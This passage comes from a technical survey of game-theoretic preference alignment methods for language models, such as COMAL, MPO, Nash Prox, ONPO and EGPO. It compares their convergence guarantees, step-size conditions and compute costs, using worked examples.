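| τ | Divergence divided by, per round | Outer rounds | Inner steps per round | Total steps |
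|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 108 | 12 | about 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 3 | 468 | about 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 437 | 1 | about 46,000 | about 46,000 |

The outer loop is useful in practice because developers can keep τ at 0.1 or even 1 and do about a thirtieth of the work that τ = 0.01 requires.

The gain depends on the margins, which can be arbitrarily small. In the mixture of two rater groups with a 60/40 split, the margins are about 0.014, 0.014 and 0.036. With τ = 0.1, an exact round reduces the divergence by about 1%, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 440 rounds. The choice of policy matters little in that game, but the example shows why a rate that holds for all games would be hard to get. Liu and colleagues think such a rate is unlikely for algorithms of this type. They write that a rate that depends on the game may be possible, but that its parameter could be arbitrarily bad and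 hard to estimate for a language model.

### The condition on the Nash policy

The theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. This is a strong assumption for language models, although Liu and colleagues call it mild. It is weaker than the assumption in the analyses of Direct Nash Optimization and INPO that the trained policy's log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the initial policy's.

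If a response w is a strict Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response by a margin of at least m > 0, the only Nash policy always answers w. The initial policy of a language model, however, can produce an enormous number of responses. The theorem therefore excludes every game with a strict Condorcet winner, including every Bradley-Terry game with a single best response, even though these games are the easiest to solve.

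Cyclic games often fail the condition too. If a Nash policy uses all n responses, each response must have a margin of zero against it, meaning that it wins exactly half the time. This gives n equations whose coefficients form an antisymmetric matrix. When n is even, such a matrix is invertible except by coincidence, and the only solution is then zero, which is not a policy. Even when n is odd, every response must still win half the time. A language model can produce gibberish, and it is hard to believe that gibberish would do this against good answers.

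Only the proof of convergence needs the condition. The inequality KL(π_N ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_N ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) and the bound on the average policy both hold without it. The bound implies that if the policies converge, their limit is a Nash policy, because their average converges to the same limit and no opponent has an advantage over it.

With a strict Condorcet winner, they do settle. The divergence KL(π_N ‖ π_t) is then −log π_t(w). Always answering w beats π_{t+1} by at least m · (1 − π_{t+1}(w)), so the exact equation gives

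−log π_{t+1}(w) ≤ −log π_t(w) − (m/τ) · (1 − π_{t+1}(w)).

While the policy still gives other answers, each round lowers the left-hand side by a matching amount. That side cannot fall below zero, so π_t(w) goes to one. Suppose w is a long answer with an initial log-probability of −200, and m and τ are both 0.1. Each round then raises the log-probability by at least about 1, so w becomes likely after about 200 rounds. With τ = 0.01, 20 rounds are enough, though each takes far longer. Convergence remains unproved in the cases in between, where the Nash policy mixes several responses and excludes others.

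### What happens to the anchor

Developers also use the KL penalty to keep a model close to a policy they trust, and moving the reference policy gives that up. Multiplying the updates of all rounds shows why:

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp((1/τ) · [g_2(y) + … + g_{T+1}(y)]).

One round can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), so T rounds can change them by up to e^(T/τ). With τ = 0.1, three rounds allow a factor of about 10¹³, enough to make a one-in-a-billion harmful answer common if the preference model wrongly favours it.

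Liu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that the policy might drift too far and lose quality. They respond partly with the theorem that every exact round brings the policy closer to the Nash policy, and partly with benchmark scores. The theorem doesn't help if the preference oracle is wrong, because the Nash policy is then wrong too.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same outer loop independently. MPO builds on magnetic mirror descent, the algorithm behind the convergence proof for *RSPO*, in which the reference policy is the "magnet". Each inner step chooses the policy π that maximises

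average win rate of π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_k),

where π_k is the current policy. The penalty for leaving π_ref is part of the maximisation itself, while the inner loop described earlier puts it into the reward. The two are mathematically equivalent once the step size changes from η to η/(1 + ητ). In the theory, each inner step divides the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + ητ, provided that η is small enough. Wang, Ma and colleagues also show that replacing the magnet by each equilibrium in turn leads to a Nash policy of the original game.

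The theorem does not assume that the Nash policy gives every response positive probability, but its proof has a gap where that assumption would help. The proof assumes that each round moves every policy that is not a Nash policy strictly closer to one, over a set that can include policies that give some responses zero probability. A round may leave such a policy unchanged even if it is not a Nash policy, because the penalised solution gives zero probability to any response that its reference policy excludes.

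Liu and colleagues say that MPO's guarantee requires exact inner solutions, but theirs does not. MPO's main theorem assumes an inner loop of unlimited length. An appendix to the MPO paper adds a result for approximate solutions, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√N over N rounds. The proof measures distance by squared differences between probabilities, so the result does not cover the KL penalty that MPO uses.

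The practical algorithm departs from the theory in a more important way. To save memory, MPO keeps one frozen copy of the model and uses it both as the reference policy and as the opponent, replacing it with the current policy at regular intervals. Between replacements, all the win rates are therefore win rates against the *old* policy. The inner loop then heads for

π_ref(y) · exp(g_ref(y)/τ) / Z,

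which is a plain self-play step with η = 1/τ. Stopping the inner loop early gives the same kind of step with a smaller η. In the three-response game, either version would spiral away from the Nash policy. To match the theorem, the opponent's answers would have to come from the current policy, which needs no extra model.

The training runs replaced the reference policy only three or four times, so they would not have revealed the problem. In one comparison, keeping the reference policy fixed throughout did clearly worse than moving it. This supports moving it, but doesn't test convergence to a Nash policy.

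### Nash Prox: a fixed anchor and a moving one

Tiapkin and colleagues use an outer loop for a different purpose. They want the equilibrium of the regularised game around the original reference policy, so they never give up that anchor. Their analysis of plain self-play policy gradient needs a strong enough penalty to guarantee stability, and they get the extra strength from a second penalty that pulls towards the previous outer policy. In each round, a player pays

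τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ′ · KL(π ‖ π_t),

where π_ref is fixed, π_t is the result of the last round, and τ′ is the strength of the second penalty. Up to a constant, the two penalties equal a single one of strength τ + τ′ towards a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_t, so the same inner loop can solve the game. As the rounds settle, the second penalty vanishes and the first remains.

The fixed anchor gives this outer loop a proven convergence rate. After k rounds, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium has fallen by a factor of (1 + τ/(2τ′))^k, down to a floor that depends on the inner errors. With τ′ = 10τ, each round reduces the divergence by about 5%. The rate vanishes as τ goes to zero, the case COMAL addresses. Nash Prox therefore leaves open how fast COMAL converges, and its equilibrium is still biased towards π_ref.

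The practical version replaces the outer loop by a moving average. It keeps a second network, the target, whose weights θ_target follow the trained weights θ after every gradient step:

θ_target ← (1 − κ) · θ_target + κ · θ.

A small κ makes the target lag by about 1/κ steps, so 1/κ acts as the number of inner steps. Tiapkin and colleagues found that reducing κ during training helped, which lengthens the inner loops. The loss is IPO's, with the two log-probability anchors weighted by τ and τ′. Averaging weights only roughly approximates the previous round's policy, and their convergence proof covers the version with separate rounds.

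The experiments used simulated games in which random matrices generate the preferences and no Bradley-Terry model fits. Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox had a smaller exploitability gap in the regularised game than Nash-MD, online versions of IPO and DPO, and a two-step method called EGPO. The gaps of all the competing methods fluctuated during training.

### Reference updates in GRPO

Some developers had already been moving the reference policy without any game in mind. Liu and colleagues point out that the GRPO training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, maximised a KL-penalised reward and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. If the reward is the win rate within the group, this procedure becomes COMAL. GRPO departs from the single subproblem because its opponent moves, but the regularised game requires a moving opponent.

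With an ordinary reward, the same procedure has a simpler effect. If the reward r(y) does not depend on an opponent, n exact rounds give

π(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp(n · r(y)/τ),

which is the solution of a single problem with penalty τ/n. Moving the reference policy then amounts to weakening the penalty gradually, and the policy ends up at the highest-reward responses. Only when the reward depends on the opponent does the outer loop change where training goes, because weakening the penalty under plain self-play would send the policy into a spiral.

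## Optimistic and extragradient updates: stabilising the sequence without an inner loop

COMAL converges because each outer round scores responses against the policy that the round ends with, but finding that policy takes an inner loop. Guessing it takes less computation. Extragradient methods take a trial step and use its result as the guess. Optimistic methods assume that the win rates will change in the next round as they did in the last one. Both keep the proximal steps of plain self-play, but the policies spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it.

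Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace the ideas behind optimistic and extragradient updates to papers by Korpelevich in 1976, Popov in 1980 and Nemirovski in 2004. Nemirovski's version of the extragradient method, mirror-prox, can measure distance by KL divergence.

### Two ways to guess the next opponent

One extragradient iteration has two parts:

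1. Take an ordinary self-play step from π_t to get a trial policy, q_t(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η g_t(y)) / Z, where g_t is the win rate against π_t.
2. Measure the win rate g_q of responses against q_t. Then go back to π_t and step again, π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η g_q(y)) / Z′.

The trial policy serves only as an opponent, and training discards it afterwards.

The optimistic update avoids the trial step. It forecasts the next win rate as g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}), the current value plus its latest change:

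π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(2η g_t(y) − η g_{t−1}(y)) / Z.

The first round has no earlier win rate, so it uses the plain update. Multiplying the updates from all rounds together gives the plain self-play formula, except that the latest opponent counts twice and the first is not counted.

The same update also has a two-step form. It keeps an auxiliary policy π′_t and computes

π′_{t+1} ∝ π′_t · exp(η g_t), then π_{t+1} ∝ π′_{t+1} · exp(η g_t).

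The second step uses g_t as a forecast of g_{t+1}. Since π_t ∝ π′_t · exp(η g_{t−1}), eliminating the auxiliary policies gives back the single-step formula.

| Update | Subproblems per iteration | Rounds of sampling per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 1 | 1 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 2 |
| Optimistic, single-step form | 1 | 1 |
| Optimistic, two-step form | 2 | 1 |

The single-step form appears to need the least computation, but it requires each new response's win rate against both the current policy and the previous one. The second win rate takes extra comparisons, though developers don't need to generate more responses if they keep the old ones.

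### The three-response game

With η = 0.3, the trial step from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is the earlier self-play step, and it gives the trial policy (0.1934, 0.4938, 0.3127). Against this policy, a, b and c win 39.6%, 45.2% and 64.0% of the time, compared with 39%, 46% and 64% against the starting policy. The actual update starts again from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), uses the new win rates, and gives (0.1940, 0.4931, 0.3130).

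The difference from the trial policy is tiny, but it reverses the direction of the drift. The next table shows the KL divergence from the Nash policy over three iterations.

| Iteration | Plain self-play | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12204 | 0.12204 | 0.12204 |
| 1 | 0.12245 | 0.12163 | 0.12245 |
| 2 | 0.12287 | 0.12121 | 0.12205 |
| 3 | 0.12330 | 0.12078 | 0.12163 |

The optimistic update starts with a plain step, so it loses ground once and then recovers.

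Every policy wins exactly half the time against this Nash policy, so the change in KL divergence is the logarithm of the average of exp(η × margin) under π_t. This is approximately η times the current policy's own margin against the opponent, plus η²/2 times the variance of the margins. In plain self-play the opponent is the current policy, so the first term is zero and the variance term gives a change of 0.00041. The reversal occurs because the current policy wins only 49.72% of the time against the trial policy, which makes the first term −0.00083 and the sum −0.00041.

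In a linear approximation near the Nash policy, the optimistic and extragradient updates both reduce the KL divergence by 0.39% per step, the same rate at which plain self-play increases it.

### A bound for every preference game

The extragradient argument also works when the Nash policy excludes some responses. Each of the two proximal steps satisfies the identity behind the inner-loop proof. Adding the two leaves one error term, because the trial step used win rates against π_t and the final step used win rates against q_t. Pinsker's inequality bounds this error, and for any opponent π the result is

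η · [P(π ≻ q_t) − ½] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) − (1 − η/2) · [KL(q_t ‖ π_t) + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ q_t)].

If π is a Nash policy, the left-hand side cannot be negative, so for any η up to 2, the distance to the Nash policy never grows.

Summing over T iterations bounds the average of the trial policies:

P(π ≻ average trial policy) − ½ ≤ KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT).

This bound doesn't have the η/8 term of plain self-play, so developers need not shrink the step size. In the three-response game with η = 2, it guarantees an exploitability gap of 0.01 after 81 iterations, or 162 rounds of sampling, whereas plain self-play needed about 8,000. But the guarantee again applies to an average policy, which is impractical to deploy.

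### ONPO: one batch, two fits

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who also developed INPO, brought the optimistic update to language models in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025). Their method, optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO), uses the two-step form and fits each step with the IPO loss. In each round, the current policy π_t generates pairs of responses and the preference oracle picks the winners. One fit on these pairs starts from π′_t and gives π′_{t+1}. A second fit on the same pairs starts from π′_{t+1} and gives π_{t+1}.

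The two-step form suits IPO because pairs sampled from π_t give information only about win rates against π_t, so they cannot provide the g_{t−1} in the single-step formula.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with exact steps, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain self-play. They state the bound as 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the initial one. But their step size cannot exceed ½, so for D above ¼ their proof gives (4D + 1)/T instead, which matters for language models because their D is large.

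ONPO's improvement over plain self-play grows as the target gets stricter. Holding the best-of-1,000 opponent to an advantage of 0.1 takes about 143 rounds under ONPO's bound and 345 under plain self-play's. An advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,430 and 34,500 rounds, respectively.

ONPO's language-model runs do not meet the theorem's conditions. They use η = 100, 200 times the largest step the theorem allows, and last three or five rounds. They also output the last policy, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

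They leave out the penalty on purpose. In their analysis, the change in win rates between rounds cancels against how far the policy moved, but a penalty would add the change in log-probabilities, which does not cancel. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same kind of cancellation for games with uncertain preference probabilities, and its proof also works with averages.

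### EGPO: extragradient steps on the regularised game

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, do keep the penalty. They avoid the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe by treating the penalty exactly inside each proximal step, so only the win rates need forecasting. Their update is

q_t ∝ π_t^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ) · exp(η g_t), then π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ) · exp(η g_q).

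The guarantee covers the last policy. If η is at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses, then on average

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π* ‖ π_1) + 4σ² log(3N)/τ,

where π* is the regularised equilibrium and σ² measures the noise in the estimated win rates.

Without noise, EGPO needs far fewer rounds of sampling than the earlier inner loop when τ is small, judging by their bounds. In the three-response game with τ = 0.1, EGPO's bound guarantees that the divergence falls to a hundredth of its starting value within about 325 iterations, or 650 rounds of sampling. This is more than the 468 steps in Liu and colleagues' theorem for the inner loop. With τ = 0.01, EGPO needs about 6,500 rounds and the inner loop 46,000, because the inner loop's largest step size shrinks with τ while EGPO's hardly changes.

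Zhou and colleagues use this to approximately solve the original game without an outer loop. They set τ to ε/(4 log N) and start from a uniform reference policy. The last policy has a duality gap of at most ε after a number of steps that grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. This result requires exact win rates.

The step-size condition is hard to meet with a language model because the largest allowed η shrinks as the number of possible responses, N, grows. With ten billion possible responses, η could be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This dependence on N is probably an artefact of the proof, since the inner-loop proof bounds the effect of a changed opponent without using N.

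Noise is the other difficulty, because more rounds of training do not remove the term 4σ² log(3N)/τ, which grows as τ shrinks. In the three-response game with τ = 0.1, reducing this term to 0.001 takes about 22,000 yes-or-no comparisons per response per round. The analysis also assumes an independent estimate for every response, and a language model has far too many possible responses for that.

EGPO's practical contribution is to replace each fit with a single gradient step. Zhou and colleagues write the proximal step as a gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. The loss compares two responses, y and y′, with a third from the opponent, which is π_t for the trial step and q_t for the final one. The gradient step and the proximal step are identical if y and y′ are sampled uniformly from all responses and each response has its own free parameter.

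Neither condition holds for a language model. Most uniformly drawn texts would be gibberish, and responses share parameters. Zhou and colleagues approximate uniform sampling by generating text at a high temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, and choosing only among the ten most likely tokens. They acknowledge that every update takes two rounds, and call for designs that need fewer samples.

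### OMPO: conversations with several turns

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, apply the optimistic update to conversations and step-by-step reasoning in a method called optimistic multi-step preference optimisation (OMPO). Raters compare the two players' partial conversations after every turn, and each player's payoff is the sum of its win rates over the turns. The equilibrium can therefore differ from the Nash policy of a game that compares only finished conversations.

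Each player sees only its own conversation, so standard algorithms for games with a shared state do not apply. OMPO instead uses occupancy measures, which give the probability that a policy reaches a particular conversation and then produces a particular answer. The payoff written in these variables is again an average over pairs. The update is the single-step optimistic one, with the probabilities at each turn constrained to be consistent with those at the turn before.

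With exact updates, OMPO needs at most

10 H log(1/d_min)/(βε)

updates for an exploitability gap of ε. Here H is the number of turns, β is the step size, and d_min is a lower bound on the starting policy's occupancy measure. The authors' plain version needs 16 H⁴ log(1/π_min)/ε², where π_min is a lower bound on the starting policy's probabilities. For one-turn answers with log-probabilities down to −200 and a gap of 0.1, this comes to about 28,000 updates instead of 320,000. The guarantee is for the policy that corresponds to the average occupancy measure, so it is an average-iterate result.

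The language-model version replaces most of this with estimates. It compares the best and worst new answers with five answers kept from the previous policy, which supplies the g_{t−1} term. The first of its three iterations has no previous policy, so it is a plain step.

### Does the last policy converge without a penalty?

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves that the last iterate of the optimistic update converges to a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of two-player games, even when the Nash policy is not unique or does not use every response. The theorem requires a step size η below 1/(3L), where L measures how strongly one player's choice affects the other's payoffs. In a preference game, win-rate margins never exceed one half, so L is at most 1/2 and any η below 2/3 works. The theorem covers games with a strict Condorcet winner.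 It also covers games whose Nash policy mixes some responses and excludes others, for which COMAL's convergence remains unproved.

Probabilities close to zero made the proof difficult. A policy may stop moving because it has reached an equilibrium, or because a response that would beat it is still too rare to make a difference. Orabona needed a separate argument to show that the sequence cannot converge to a policy of the second kind, and found it with the help of ChatGPT. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

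Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, do give a convergence rate. Like COMAL's theorem, their result requires that some Nash policy give every response positive probability. It also requires ηL < ½, where L is the largest margin in the game. After a burn-in period, the KL divergence from a Nash policy π* shrinks at least geometrically. If there are several Nash policies, π* is the one closest to the initial policy in KL divergence, and it stays the closest throughout training.

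Two constants set the speed. One is p_min, the smallest probability in π*. The other, C, measures how strongly the game pushes back. For each policy, take the largest margin of any response against it, in either direction, and divide by the policy's distance from its closest Nash policy. C is the smallest such ratio. After the burn-in, each round removes a fraction of the divergence of order η² p_min³ C². The burn-in lasts for a number of rounds of order

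KL(π* ‖ π_1)³ · (ηL)² · N² / ((1 − 4η²L²) · C⁴ · p_min⁶),

apart from a factor that is usually 1. Earlier bounds were exponential in 1/p_min. For a game with 100 responses and a uniform Nash policy, the old rate contained a factor of about e^(−1,380), and the new one contains 10⁻⁶.

In the three-response game, p_min is 0.27 and C is 0.275. The burn-in ends once the divergence is below p_min, and the starting policy's divergence is only 0.122, so there is no burn-in. With η = 1, the theorem gives a rate of order 0.15% per round, while the linear approximation gives 4.6%. At the largest step size the theorem allows, just under 1.25, the approximation gives a hundredfold reduction in about 60 rounds.

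Chen and colleagues also give a formula for C that multiplies by the number of responses, but the inequalities require dividing by it. The formula gives about 1.9 for this game. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which uses only C's definition, but C can be very small in a large game.

The theorem's constants make it useless for predicting how the method will behave on language models. If the least-used response has a probability of one in a thousand, p_min³ is one in a billion, and the burn-in bound contains a factor of 10¹⁸. Chen and colleagues think neither bound is tight. They tested the method only on simulated games with 10 or 100 responses.

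The burn-in is real, however, and includes the time that rare but strong responses need to become common. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −200 and wins 60% of the time against the current policy. With η = 1, its log-probability rises by about 0.1 per round, so it needs about 2,000 rounds to become common.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in general zero-sum games with a unique Nash equilibrium that gives every option positive probability, the optimistic update's rate must depend exponentially on the smallest equilibrium probability. This casts some doubt on how far polynomial constants can extend. Their games allow the two players to have different options, so the result does not directly contradict the theorem for preference games. For both to hold, either the symmetry of preference games must help or C must become extremely small in the hard cases.

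## Guarantees and computational cost beside direct policy optimisation

Optimistic updates, regularised games and outer loops all require several rounds of sampling, which raises the question of what a developer gains over optimising the policy directly. Direct optimisation can mean two procedures. One fits the policy once to a fixed set of preference pairs, as DPO and IPO did in their original form. The other follows the gradient of the regularised game and samples new responses after every update. The two can use the same loss but produce different policies.

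### One fit against a frozen opponent

Fitting IPO once to pairs from the reference policy is equivalent to one exact proximal step. It gives the best reply to the reference policy under a KL penalty of strength τ = 1/η. This holds for any η because, with only one step, there is no sequence of updates that could spiral.

The drawback is that the opponent never changes. In the three-response game with τ = 0.1, the fitted policy loses to its best opponent 64% of the time, while the regularised equilibrium loses to its best opponent only 52.9% of the time. Training longer on the same pairs doesn't close this gap, because the fit is already at its optimum. DPO does worse, losing to its best opponent 80% of the time.

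### Online IPO is a policy gradient

The second kind of direct method, Online IPO, keeps the IPO loss but samples a new pair of responses from the current policy at each gradient step. Tiapkin and colleagues show that it is the same algorithm as a plain policy gradient in self-play.

Suppose the current policy produces y and y′, and let p be 1 if the preference oracle picks y and 0 if it picks y′. Write

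d = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

The player wants to lower the opponent's win rate plus τ times its own KL divergence from π_ref. A standard estimate of the gradient is

[½ − p + τd] · ∇[log π(y) − log π(y′)],

in which each response serves as the other's baseline. The IPO loss with π_ref as the anchor and η = 1/τ is

[d − (p − ½)/τ]².

Its gradient, with the sampled responses held fixed, is the expression above multiplied by 2/τ. The two methods therefore agree on every sample, apart from a constant and the clipping that the analysis adds. (The paper prints the target as p/(2τ), which is right if p is −1 for a loss instead of 0.)

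### Why the proof needs a strong penalty

A gradient step improves the policy against a frozen copy of itself, but the copy then changes too. The proof has to show that the improvement is larger than the harm done by changing the copy.

It uses three constants. A unit change in the network's parameters shifts the policy's probabilities by at most G, summed over responses. The squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the exploitability gap of the regularised game, which rules out flat regions far from the solution. L bounds the curvature. If the gradient has length s and the step size is γ, the step gains about γs² against the frozen copy. The movement of the opponent costs at most

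γGs · √(gap/(2τ)) ≤ γs² · G/(2√(mτ)).

If τm ≥ G², the loss is at most half the gain. With γ = 1/(2L), the curvature term cancels another quarter of the gain. The remaining quarter is enough to multiply the gap by at most 1 − γm/2 at each step, which is the rate in the theorem.

The condition τm ≥ G² is hard to meet. For a policy with one free parameter per response, a calculation near the equilibrium of the three-response game gives G² ≈ 0.38 and m ≈ 0.23τ, so τ must be at least about 1.3. At that strength, the equilibrium barely differs from the reference policy. The constant m also shrinks as rare responses become less probable, so the condition would be much harder to meet for a language model.

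The condition may be a limitation of the proof more than of the method. In the three-response game, a linear approximation shows that small enough exact gradient steps converge near the equilibrium for every τ > 0. Tiapkin and colleagues leave the question open for neural networks. In their simulations, the gap rises and falls during training when τ is small, but a policy that spirals in towards the equilibrium can also produce this pattern.

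The proximal loop of Nash Prox adds a second penalty, which raises the total penalty strength in the inner game to τ + τ′, so a large enough τ′ satisfies the condition for any τ. However, a larger τ′ requires more outer rounds. With τ = 0.1 and τ′ = 1.2, the bound guarantees that the divergence from the equilibrium falls to a hundredth of its initial value after about 113 rounds.

Using sampled comparisons also adds computation. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, noise contributes in proportion to the square of the step size, so smaller steps suppress it. Here the moving opponent makes part of the noise proportional to the step size, and the proof compensates with batches that grow during training. To reach a gap of ε, the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε² when there is one prompt and each response has its own parameter, and as 1/ε⁴ when the policy shares parameters across prompts.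 The proximal loop does not change either growth rate.

### The methods side by side

In the next table, the current policy generates new responses in each round of sampling. The oracle column counts comparisons per prompt in one round. The memory column counts the policies whose weights must be available during training, excluding the preference oracle.

| Method | Preferences | Converges to | Which policy | Rounds of sampling | Oracle calls | Policies in memory |
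|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one fit | Bradley-Terry | RLHF solution | the fitted one | 1 | 1 per pair | 1 |
| IPO, one fit | general | best reply to the policy that wrote the pairs | the fitted one | 1 | 1 per pair | 1 |
| Online IPO | general | regularised equilibrium | last, if τm ≥ G² | 1 per gradient step | 1 per pair | 2 |
| Nash-MD | general | regularised equilibrium | last | 1 per gradient step | 1 per pair | 2 |
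| Nash Prox | general | regularised equilibrium | last | outer × inner steps | 1 per pair | 3 |
| EGPO | general | regularised equilibrium | last | 2 per iteration | 2 | 3 |
| INPO | general | regularised equilibrium | last | 1 per step | 11 for 8 candidates | 1 |
| SPPO | general | Nash policy | average | 1 per iteration | 10 for 5 candidates | 1 |
| ONPO | general | Nash policy | average | 1 per iteration | at least 1 per pair | 1 |
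| COMAL | general | Nash policy | last | outer × inner steps | up to 10 for 5 candidates | 1 |

COMAL is the only method in the table whose last policy converges to a Nash policy of the original game, and its theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives every available response nonzero probability. All the entries under "converges to" describe idealised versions of the methods, with exact steps or enough samples. The entries for gradient methods also rely on assumptions about how the network represents policies.

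The main advantage of working in rounds is lower memory use, as the memory column shows. INPO and COMAL need log-probabilities under two anchors, the current policy π_t and the reference policy π_ref. Both anchors are frozen while the network trains on one batch of pairs, so a developer can compute the log-probabilities once, store them and unload the anchors. Online IPO trains on new responses at every gradient step, so the reference policy has to stay in memory.

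Adapters reduce this difference in memory use. In their language-model experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights (LoRA adapters) on top of a frozen four-billion-parameter model. Policies that share the same frozen base differ only in their adapters, so three of them need little more memory than one.

### What a run costs

In Liu and colleagues' language-model experiments, each iteration generates five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, so the 18 iterations produce 900,000 responses. Every iterative method they tested took around 100 hours on eight NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards, or about 800 GPU-hours. Including training, this is about 5.6 hours per iteration and 3.2 GPU-seconds per response.

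Five candidates form ten pairs, so finding the best and worst can take up to 1.8 million comparisons over the run. At one minute each, people would need 30,000 hours, which is why the oracle in such experiments is a model. Here the oracle was an equal mixture of two reward models. Each scores a response on its own, so ten scores per prompt, two for each candidate, are enough to determine all ten comparisons. A preference model that reads both responses together would need a separate pass for each pair.

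INPO's knockout tournament saves comparisons, but it relies on preferences being transitive: if response A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. If preferences are cyclic, the winner depends on which responses are compared first.

Liu and colleagues state that COMAL's compute per iteration differs by only a few percent from that of the other algorithms they tested. This is plausible for INPO, because COMAL runs the same code and occasionally replaces the reference policy. It is also plausible for iterative IPO, because COMAL adds one more scoring pass for each training response, and scoring a finished text takes a single pass through the network, whereas generating it takes one pass per token.

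The DPO and IPO baselines went through the instruction set once, while the iterative methods went through it three times and so used about three times as many responses. The claim therefore does not mean that COMAL needs almost the same compute as one DPO fit.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared a single DPO fit with iterative DPO on a smaller scale, training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 4,700 prompts. The single fit took 0.92 hours. Iterative DPO took 2.67 hours over three rounds, each using a different third of the prompts and eight candidates per prompt. Its average win rate against two fixed sets of answers was 73%, compared with 63% for the single fit. The win rate was 62% after the second round, so the gain appeared only in the third.

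The true preferences in that experiment followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the gain from the extra 1.75 hours did not come from handling cycles. Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute part of it to the separate preference model that iterative methods train. When they passed that model's probabilities to a single DPO-style fit, the win rate rose to 68% in 1.55 hours. But with 45% of the training labels flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11% while the single fit scored 38%, because every round relied on the same unreliable preference model.

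Nash-MD requires computation that the other methods avoid, because each token of its mixture opponent's answer takes a pass through both the current policy and the reference policy. A pair with one answer from each player therefore takes three passes per token position instead of two. Munos and colleagues chose the mixture to avoid storing and sampling from all past policies, which would be worse.

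Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours. They attribute this to mixture sampling in Nash-MD and to the available code for EGPO, which repeatedly moves the optimiser's state in and out of memory. A better implementation of EGPO could therefore be much faster. The estimate is of the same order as the 800 GPU-hours that Liu and colleagues used for each iterative run, with a model twice as large.

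### Learning the game from samples

The costs so far assume that the algorithm already has the win-rate information it needs. Learning win rates from comparisons is a separate problem, because the policy determines which responses are compared. In the earlier worst case for INPO, the number of samples needed can grow like e^(1/(4τ)) when τ is small. At τ = 1/1500, the value in COMAL's first round, this factor is e^375, or about 10^163.

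To remove this factor, Nan and colleagues propose ENPO, an algorithm with a separate explorer policy. In each iteration, ENPO adds responses from the explorer and an earlier policy to a growing dataset, then estimates how often each stored response beats the current policy. It fits the next policy to these estimates and picks a new explorer. The new explorer is the policy on whose responses the next policy could still differ most from some alternative, relative to how well the existing pairs determine that difference.

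The extra term that stabilises ENPO's policy update looks like the exploration bonus in an earlier method for Bradley-Terry preferences, but it has the opposite sign, so all exploration comes from the explorer.

Nan and colleagues prove that the total gap over T iterations grows only as √T, so the gap of the best policy found shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The dependence on 1/τ is polynomial. But the guarantee is still far from practical. At iteration t the dataset holds t(t+1) responses, and the analysis compares each with t new ones, which adds up to about 26 million comparisons after 100 iterations and about 250 billion after 1,000. For τ = 0.1, with every other constant at its most favourable, the bound on the average gap drops below one only after trillions of iterations. The theorem matters for much smaller τ, where the exponential factor is large. It also assumes a finite set of candidate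 policies and an exact search for the explorer, which the language-model version replaces with approximations.

Earlier work avoided the exponential with stronger tools. According to Nan and colleagues, Chenlu Ye and co-authors obtained a √T bound in 2024 with an algorithm that fits a general preference model and then calls a minimax oracle, a routine that returns the equilibrium of any regularised game. Unlike the preference oracle, which answers comparisons, the minimax oracle only does computation, so calling it requires no extra human judgements, but it hides the computation in the whole inner loop.

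Nan and colleagues also show that BENPO, a variant of ENPO that uses such an oracle, has a total gap of order log T/τ, again without an exponential factor. Instead of training an explorer policy, BENPO searches the possible responses to each prompt for the most informative one. This search poses no problem for the theoretical result, but it is infeasible for texts of several hundred tokens.

### Preferences with a simple structure

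Learning gets easier if preferences follow a simple pattern. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a list of d numbers, its features φ(y), and assume that

P(y ≻ y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)).

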